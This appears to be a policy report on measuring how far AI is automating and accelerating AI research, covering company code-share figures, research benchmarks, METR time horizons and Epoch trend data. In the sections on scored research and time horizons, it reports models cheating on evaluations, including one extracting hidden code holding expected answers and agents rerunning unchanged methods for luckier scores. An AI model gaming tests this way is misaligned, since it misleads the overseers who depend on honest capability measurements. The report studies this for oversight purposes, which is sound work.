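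OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' work is more informative about which parts of research they have reached. The company sorted the text its agents produced by phase of a research project, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. This pattern fits the ladder that Toner and colleagues describe. However, the amount of text is a poor guide to the importance of a decision, because an agent might decide in one sentence whether an experiment is worth running and then write thousands of lines of code to run it.

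Some of the better evidence comes from researchers asking colleagues for help less often. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical support declined, and the company knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the traffic. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. These records of behaviour do not depend on anyone guessing how fast they would work without AI. They are good evidence that agents have taken over a real part of research work, but they do not show how much time this saved, because researchers may have spent that time supervising agents.

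### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table sets out what each company counts.

| Measure | What the company counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Google, code share | New code across the whole company that AI generated and engineers approved | 75% (April 2026) |
| Anthropic, code share | Lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic, code share in its listing documents | "Contributions" to its code, without a definition | Over 90% (September 2026) |
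| Anthropic, output per engineer | Average daily volume of code, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times (July to September 2026) |
| Anthropic, staff poll | Median estimate of output with AI, compared with no AI | About 4 times (March 2026) |
| Anthropic, automation index | AI research and development that Claude "leads", as rated by Anthropic's models | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI, agent workload | Agents' running time for each day of human labour in its research organisation | 3.1 workdays (August 2026) |
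| OpenAI, agent spending | Daily AI use of the median researcher, at customer prices | Over $600 (August 2026) |

Anthropic's code share was slightly higher than Google's in the spring of 2026, but the difference may reflect what each company counted. Anthropic's two figures from that time differ by about ten points purely because of what they include, and that gap is wider than the one between its production figure and Google's. Google's figure also covers a much larger range of software, so its AI researchers might delegate far more or far less of their coding than the company average.

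The workload figures are also hard to compare, because they count different groups of people. Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour worked by the people directing them, while OpenAI's worked 3.1 hours for every hour worked by anyone in its research organisation. If half the people in an organisation ran agents at Anthropic's ratio and the other half ran none, the overall average would be three, so the two companies could be using agents to almost the same extent.

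A government would do better to track several measures at one company over time, using fixed definitions. If agent hours doubled but the number of useful experiments stayed the same and staff spent more time on review, the company would be using more AI without getting much more research from it. If useful experiments also doubled, on the same number of chips, that would be much better evidence of acceleration. Fixed definitions are especially important because companies that sell AI have a commercial interest in reporting high figures.

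A single measure can mislead even when it is accurate. If a government had set its trigger at AI writing 80 per cent of a company's merged code, Anthropic would have crossed it by May 2026. Three months later, the company still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

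## Tests of AI on research tasks, and the algorithmic speedups it finds

Tests measure AI's abilities more directly than company records of how much work staff hand to it. Staff may delegate more than AI can handle, or less, whereas in a test someone outside the model sets the task and scores the result. By mid-2026, models were beating skilled people at research tasks that came with a score to improve, but they did much worse when the task didn't specify what counted as a good answer.

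### Making training code faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code, and the new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

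Comparing the models is informative because they all faced the same task. But Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup, since the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Companies have spent years tuning the code for their largest training runs, so that code probably has much less room for improvement. The human figure is also only a rough comparison, because it does not show how much faster an expert would make the code in a week.

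By Amdahl's law, even a genuine 52-fold speedup saves little if it affects a small part of the work. If the code that the model sped up were 5 per cent of a project's computing cost, the project would save about 4.9 per cent of the total. A person who made the same code four times faster would save 3.75 per cent, so the model's advantage over the person would be worth little more than 1 per cent of the budget. If the code were half of the cost, the model would save 49 per cent, and the same budget would pay for almost twice as much work. A government would therefore need to know what share of a company's computing is spent running code that AI has improved.

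### AlphaEvolve and the value of small savings

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a case in which AI sped up its own training. Gemini models propose computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best programs become starting points for the next round. The system found a way to make one of the core calculations in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Those figures imply that the calculation took up roughly 5 per cent of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about that much.

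If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1 per cent saving is worth about three days of ordinary progress. A hundred separate savings of that size would cut the computing power needed by 63 per cent. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed for this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which lets Google look for more savings. The total possible saving depends on how many inefficiencies remain.

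The same system improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide. This frees chips for all kinds of work, including AI research, but Google can make this improvement only once.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. In two days, it had also found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), which had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The post gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is unclear whether the savings at the frontier have grown. Klarna's much larger gain might simply mean that its code had more room for improvement than Google's.

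### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Optimising code is easier to automate than an investigation, in which somebody has to keep choosing what to try next. To test how well Claude makes those choices, Anthropic took records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 points where the researcher had taken a detour. It gave several Claude models only the work up to each point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

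The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. With only 129 moments, chance could move either figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so a score of 64 per cent doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. In the same test on 127 moments when they had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers choose badly a quarter of the time, a model with these scores would improve on their choices at about 31 per cent of all moments. It might equal their choices at many others, since suggesting the same good step would not count as better.

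The second set of moments also makes it less likely that the judge simply favoured other Claude models. The results suggest that a model could already offer a useful second opinion. Running an investigation is a much larger task that involves a long chain of such choices, and this test scored them one at a time.

### Whole research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on complete projects. Some developers had already done this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and announce only those accepted, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

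Kirgis and colleagues instead used the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent and asked authors from the original paper, who had spent months on the same problem, to grade its work. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving data unlike those it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use, and chips for their experiments.

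The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches, but they scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

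The agents went wrong when their first ideas ran into trouble. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using experiments too small to rule them out, and then argued that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts were not good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent.

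Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already sceptical that runaway self-improvement was close. To check whether the software around Claude had caused its mistakes, they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. That agent found a more realistic dataset but used up its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little to test its best idea properly. It made most of the same mistakes, so it is harder to attribute them to one model or one set of tools.

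The study is better evidence about open-ended projects than about AI progress as a whole. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much frontier development depends on such projects. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, AI could greatly speed up progress without being able to write a good conference paper.

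### Research with a score to improve

The same model did far better on research with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Public benchmarks already measured each behaviour. Five agents worked in parallel on each one, and each attempt involved training a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. An automatic evaluator then scored the result, and all five agents could see the score before they tried again.

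Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The top-scoring methods improved the models' results on all ten hidden benchmarks, so the agents had done more than tailor the models to the tests they knew about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But unlike the agents, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore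 don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and AI.

They also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that human ideas add little once a problem has a good benchmark, though people had chosen the problems and the benchmarks.

The contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' study is informative because both studies used the same model. In one study, the model got a reliable score about every half hour and could try something else if the score was low. In the other, it had to decide what evidence would settle the question and when to give up on an idea. Problems with quick, reliable scores should be the easiest to automate. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only after an AI system has been working for days, because each attempt would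 take much longer.

Automatic reviewers might eventually make it possible to score some open-ended research. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found many of the same flaws as the human graders. If such reviewers could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, a company could train its models on their scores. The study cannot show whether they can, because both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right each time.

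A good score may also fail to reflect good research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks that are difficult to check, AI-led research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company could then automate much of its research and make less progress than it believed.

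### From small models to frontier ones

Most of these experiments used small models, and their results might not carry over to the systems that determine which country is ahead. The agents that studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one came close to solving the problem, but Anthropic reports that their method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones it sells.

Chen and colleagues report a more successful test at that scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples from Sonnet, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72 per cent.

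This is a small instance of one AI system helping to build a more capable one, as recursive self-improvement requires. However, Sonnet improved only the model's behaviour, while the model's abilities came from earlier training. Sonnet could also create only data, not new training methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether AI could help to keep its successors safe than of whether it could extend a country's lead.

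### Time horizons

Tests of research skill can become too easy within a year or two. CORE-Bench, for example, measures whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. METR's time horizon was meant to stay useful for longer, because it has no maximum score.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons on software tasks for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 12 hours, though the model may need much less time. Claude Opus 3 had a 50 per cent horizon of about four minutes in March 2024,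 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two years later.

METR's tasks limit how long a time horizon it can measure, although the scale itself has no upper limit. Only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so one extra success changes a model's success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

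METR then ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested before publishing its assessment in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such cases, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
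|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If a government had set its trigger at 24 hours, the usual method would have put GPT-5.6 Sol below it, and the other two methods would have put the model far above it. More than one method is defensible, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed.

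METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it was a judgement rather than a direct measurement. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change any of METR's conclusions.

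New tasks would help with the ceiling but complicate any threshold already fixed. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 and said that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflected a slightly different trend (METR, 2026). A threshold in hours would need to specify the tasks, the success rate, the treatment of cheating, and what happens when METR replaces the tasks.

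### How the tests compare with OpenAI's own research

METR measures what agents can do without help, but OpenAI's staff stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Agents must therefore have completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help, even if all of them eventually succeeded. On a scale like METR's, that suggests a 50 per cent time horizon below eight hours for OpenAI's real research, compared with METR's usual estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

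The two figures are closer than they look. OpenAI's data covered six months, including work by older models, and METR's estimate ranges from five hours up. Some interventions were probably unnecessary, since researchers may step in to save time or because they have changed their minds about what they want. Real research tasks also probably have vaguer instructions than test tasks. Even so, the comparison is a reason to doubt that a model with an 11-hour horizon could do a day's research alone.

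Agents that need supervision can still be useful. If an agent does seven hours of an eight-hour task and a researcher spends ten minutes correcting it, the company has saved most of a day, even though the agent would have failed an unaided test. OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which it also expects to work under human supervision. So a company could reach its goal for automated research while its agents still did poorly on tests that allowed no help.

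OpenAI also said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this contribution does not appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about its models. Outsiders can't compare the claim with a test result without details of what the agent did and how much help it had.

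### Capacity and use

A test score is evidence of a model's capacity, meaning what it can do with particular tools, instructions and resources. It doesn't measure how much of that capacity a company uses. A company can use agents heavily for simple work, or own a very capable model but lack the chips to run many copies of it.

Public tests can also misjudge capacity inside a company. Anthropic deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model. If Anthropic's own staff have a version without those limits, outside testers could correctly report that the public model is poor at AI research while the company uses a much better one. Cheating and picking the best of many attempts inflate scores instead, so a government could not correct for these errors by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

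Even an accurate score doesn't measure how much faster AI would improve. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. Better scores make a large effect more plausible, but measuring it requires data on what companies discover and how many chips they need to do so.

The gap between capacity and use matters especially for denial. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 150 half-hour attempts took about 75 hours of training on one chip, not counting the chips that ran Claude. A country under strict export controls could easily supply that much computing power, but it would find it much harder to test the most promising methods on frontier-sized models. If that country copied a leading American model, its test scores could match America's almost immediately, even though it could run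 far fewer agents and experiments. A government that watched only the scores would conclude that its chip controls had failed, when they might still be slowing the rival's research.

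## Trend data: has AI progress itself sped up?

A government with a denial trigger wants to know whether AI progress is speeding up. Trend data measure this more directly than code share, uplift or test scores do, because the pace of progress already reflects chip shortages and every other bottleneck.

The pace of AI progress also reflects factors other than automation. While companies were handing more research to AI, they were also buying more chips, spending more money and changing how they trained models. If extra chips caused a speed-up, progress should slow again when purchases level off, but if AI's own research caused it, progress might keep speeding up. The two causes could produce similar trend data for some time.

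### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer period than any single test can, because it joins many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, then search for the values that best reproduce the scores that models actually got:

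predicted score = S(α × (C − D))

S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α is 2, a model whose ability is one unit higher should score about 88 per cent.

Suppose one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C. Their scores on B put both models on the same scale, so we can work out how much harder C is than A. Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

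A steady rise on this scale can mean very rapid progress. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. At the usual rate of improvement, the length of task that AI can complete grows about 7.6-fold each year. No acceleration in the index therefore means only that this exponential growth has not sped up.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it cautions that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

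The size of the change depends on the method. Epoch's estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, and Ho and colleagues' is 1.95. A later Epoch AI analysis compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with older kinds. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best of the others by 6, a ratio of 2.3. The first two estimates would have fallen just short of a government trigger set at a doubling, and the third would have comfortably met it.

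AI research automation probably did not cause this speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links it to the arrival of reasoning models. Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power to answer each question. Epoch's data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch examined, all of which focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The speed-up may therefore have been much weaker on work that is hard to check, which includes a lot of research.

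In 2024, Claude was still writing very little of Anthropic's code, so the clearest acceleration in the index came before agents were doing much AI research. A trigger based on the pace of progress alone could have led a government to adopt denial because of a new training method.

### Since GPT-5

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that AI was improving no faster than before. The index supports him. The best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 162.5, a rate of 14.9 points a year.

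Amodei claimed the opposite in the same month, writing that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. In Epoch's data up to 1 September, no later model had beaten Fable 5, while the trend line had reached about 165. This is weak evidence against his claim, because record scores come at irregular intervals and a single strong release could put the index back on or above the line. Fable 5's score is also uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 159 to 166.

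Amodei can also see models before the public does. Epoch's list of record-setting models does not include Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company has used in its own research. If progress sped up inside Anthropic over the summer, the public index might not show it for months.

AI's contribution could also be growing even if the pace of progress is steady. The growth models assume that improvements get harder to find. If the index would by now be rising by only 10 points a year without AI's help, but is still rising by 14, then AI has made progress 1.4 times as fast as it would have been, even though the slope has not changed. Naam's reading is a good argument against the claim that an explosion is already visible, but it does not show that AI contributes little.

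### How fast algorithms improve

One way to narrow down the cause is to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so that a model of a given ability needs a third of the computing power it did a year before. Ho and colleagues get a central estimate of six times, but their range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. They also tried other methods:

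| What Ho and colleagues compared | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The most able models, using three families of Meta's Llama models to judge how much extra computing power helps | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Models with the best algorithms, judged in the same way | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| The most able models, using all models to judge how much extra computing power helps | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
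| Later models that matched an earlier model's ability with less computing power | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 |

Much of the disagreement is about how much a model gains from extra computing power alone. Ho and colleagues estimate this from families of models that share the same training recipe and differ in size. If extra computing power helps only a little, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. The first two Llama families imply efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold a year. In the Llama 3.1 family, computing power appeared to help less, so the implied gain was twentyfold a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but see no strong reason to drop it.

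Using all models gives more data but biases the estimate downwards. Newer models tend to use both more computing power and better algorithms, so this method attributes some of the gains from algorithms to computing power.

The highest figures usually measure catch-up, meaning how quickly a developer matches a level that another has already reached. Some estimates of catch-up range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A follower may learn from the leader's published methods or train on its outputs, and the calculation leaves out the computing power the leader spent producing them. The figures therefore do not show that the leader is finding better algorithms at that rate.

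The catch-up rate strongly affects how long denial can delay a rival. Suppose a rival can use only a sixteenth of the computing power the leader used for its current model. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the rival needs two and a half years to match that model. At 16 times a year it needs one year, and at 60 times about eight months. Chinese models' average lag of seven months fits the faster rates better, though the lag also depends on how quickly Chinese companies add chips.

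The leader's own rate of efficiency improvement is the relevant figure for self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort grows as before, r (the return to research effort) rises from 1 to about 1.6. Self-sustaining acceleration would then require each point on the index to increase research by roughly 10 per cent, barely above the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. But Ho and colleagues' full range is wide enough to allow almost any answer.

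### Anthropic's test for a doubling caused by AI

Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a lasting doubling in the pace of development. This is a much stricter test than a doubled slope on a chart. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 14 points a year and now improve by 28. Without AI, they would now improve by 20, because the company bought more chips. The pace has doubled, but AI has multiplied it by only 1.4. Nobody can observe the 20-point figure, so the result depends on an estimate of it.

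Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress with its own version of the Epoch index. According to R&D World, it scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3, using a small subset of 11 benchmarks. Epoch gave the two Opus models 155.9 and 157.7. Anthropic released those two models six weeks apart, so its own scores imply a pace of about 12 points a year and Epoch's imply about 16. On both versions, the gap between the two models is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so a test of pace needs many models over a long period.

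When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it said the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reported that internal measures showed no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. It also said that the model was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR was among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

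The result was probably close on pace alone, since a little more data could move METR's estimate from 1.9 times the earlier pace to above 2. That still wouldn't show what caused the speedup, since more chips and better training methods could also have contributed.

Amodei had published his claim of drastically faster progress earlier that month. The claim and the system card can both be true, because a speed-up of 1.5 times might feel drastic to those working on it, and if it began in the summer, there would have been little time to see whether it lasted. But a government might have concluded from Amodei's essay that its trigger had been met, and would have concluded from the system card that it had not. To use Anthropic's test, a government would have to say how many months count as "sustained" and who estimates the pace without AI.

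The September result also does not cover Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*.

### Telling feedback from other causes

Mikhail Burtsev, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sets out what someone would have to measure to identify the cause. His reproduction number is

(potential gain × share that gets through) / rate at which research gets harder

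The potential gain is how much a better AI could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of that gain reaches the next model, because people may lack the time to review AI's results or the chips to test them. Suppose the potential gain is 3, half of it reaches the next model, and research gets harder at a rate of 2. The reproduction number is then 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the effect of each improvement fades. If the company improves its review process and 80 per cent of the gain reaches the next model, the number rises to 1.2 and the effect grows from one generation to the next, even though the AI is no better.

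In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips or hiring more researchers does not change the number, because it speeds up the feedback and the rise in difficulty equally.

Feedback builds up slowly when it has only just become self-amplifying. Even with unlimited research capacity, the length of the development cycle limits how fast it can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. If the number is 3, the minimum doubling time is just under four months. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the number rises slightly above 1 and later falls back, yet AGI arrives after 13 years instead of 24. He chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so these are not forecasts.

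Burtsev also shows that looking at one company at a time can mislead. In another simulation, several competing blocs each have a reproduction number below 1, but improvements that spread between them raise the combined number to about 1.15. Cutting off that exchange could therefore slow the leader as well as the rival. How much each would slow depends on how much it learns from the other, and Burtsev's figures for that are again only illustrative.

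To apply the framework, someone would need to estimate how much a better model could raise research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next model, how long each cycle takes and how quickly research is getting harder. The trial of new models against old ones described earlier would help estimate the first. Existing data do not separate the potential gain, the share that reaches the next model and the rising difficulty, so Burtsev had to assume values for all three.

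### How long a doubled slope takes to stand out

Even a government that cared only about pace would have to wait for enough data to show a speed-up. Epoch's trend line has a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90 per cent of the time. The table covers a hypothetical case in which progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year on 9 June 2026, when the fitted data end. It compares the extra points this would produce with the distance from the old trend line to the top of the band.

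| Months after the doubling | Extra points from the doubling | Points from the old trend to the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

A typical model on the new trend would rise above the band after a little more than five months. But half of the models at that point would still not be above it, and record-setting models have arrived only about every seven or eight weeks on average, so six to eight months is a more realistic wait. By then, at the doubled pace, AI would have made as much progress as it used to make in 12 to 16 months.

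This calculation assumes that the whole index rises twice as fast. On Ho and colleagues' central estimates, better algorithms account for a little over half of the yearly rise and computing power for the rest. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and computing power grew as before, the index would rise only about 1.5 times as fast, and a typical model would take about a year to rise above the band. To double the pace of the index, AI would have to almost triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

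A government could act sooner if it accepted more false alarms. In simulations with realistic noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling within two to three months, but it reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of the simulations where there was none. If a government ran this check 100 times and a real doubling was under way in ten of them, the method would raise about 34 false alarms. Even if it caught all ten doublings, fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using their method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

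## What governments can see from outside the companies

To follow up on a possible acceleration, a government needs records that AI companies hold. In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting, from AI companies or their main hardware suppliers, on how much research AI does, how much computing power companies give to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each new model's improvement comes from AI's own ideas. Governments have to rely on what companies choose to share and what governments themselves can test, observe from a distance, or steal.

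### Three observers

How much a government can learn depends on its relationship with the company. The home government can compel disclosure by law. An ally can ask for figures and for early access to models. A rival has to rely on public information and spying. The table gives a rough assessment for a leading American company, with the United States as the home government, Britain as the ally and China as the rival.

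| Measure | Home government | Ally with access | Rival | How easily companies or chance can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Before release, if the company agrees | Before release, if the company agrees | After release, or earlier through theft | Fairly easily: models cheat, and public versions may have limits |
| Code share and delegated work | Weeks or months late, unless a law requires more | Weeks or months late, plus whatever the company volunteers | Weeks or months late | Very easily: the company picks the definition |
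| Uplift | Months late, mostly from staff polls | Months late, mostly from staff polls | Months late, mostly from staff polls | Easily: people misjudge their own speed |
| Pace of AI progress | Months late, or sooner with data on unreleased models | The same | Months late | Fairly easily: a new training method can look like automation |
| Division of computing power inside the company | Only if the company volunteers it or a law requires it | Only if the company volunteers it | Only through spying | Less easily, though companies may classify jobs differently |
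| Chips and data centres | Early, from permits, suppliers and export licences | Later, from satellite images and announcements | Later, from the same sources | Hard to fake, but easy to misread |

Only the home government can force a company to hand over figures, but it needs staff who can interpret them. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

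A rival may be able to see more than the table suggests. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models. If so, its government would have fuller access to them than the US government does. It could measure a model's abilities before release and without the limits companies put on public versions. It still wouldn't know how much work American researchers give the model.

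Automation could make AI research easier to spy on. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI agents working inside companies have insider-level access to sensitive code, data and models. They worry that an attacker who took over such an agent could subtly influence the AI systems it helps to build. The same access would let a spy read the agent's instructions and results, so a company that delegates more of its research to agents may also expose more of it.

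### Models that outsiders have not seen

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much an outside observer can miss. It found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own research had probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument fails once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, the most recent of which raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9.

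Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks and some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risks. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but a government with only the public version cannot check this claim, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will last. The home government could pass a law to obtain the full text, while an ally would need Anthropic's consent.

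Studies like this are also slow. METR's took about three months, and if AI progress doubled in speed, that would be enough time for what used to be six months of progress.

The delay between internal use and release also distorts comparisons between countries. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. If American companies use a model internally for four months before releasing it and Chinese companies release theirs immediately, the real gap is ten and a half months. If Chinese companies also wait four months, the gap is still six and a half months. An outside government would need to know both delays, but companies rarely announce a model on the day their staff start using it.

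A growing delay before a company releases its newest model might be a warning, since a company whose model speeds up its research has a reason to keep that model to itself. But companies also delay releases for safety testing or because they lack the chips to serve customers.

### The British government's warning

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a testing body set up in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers how well models perform on simplified AI research tasks. The institute's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

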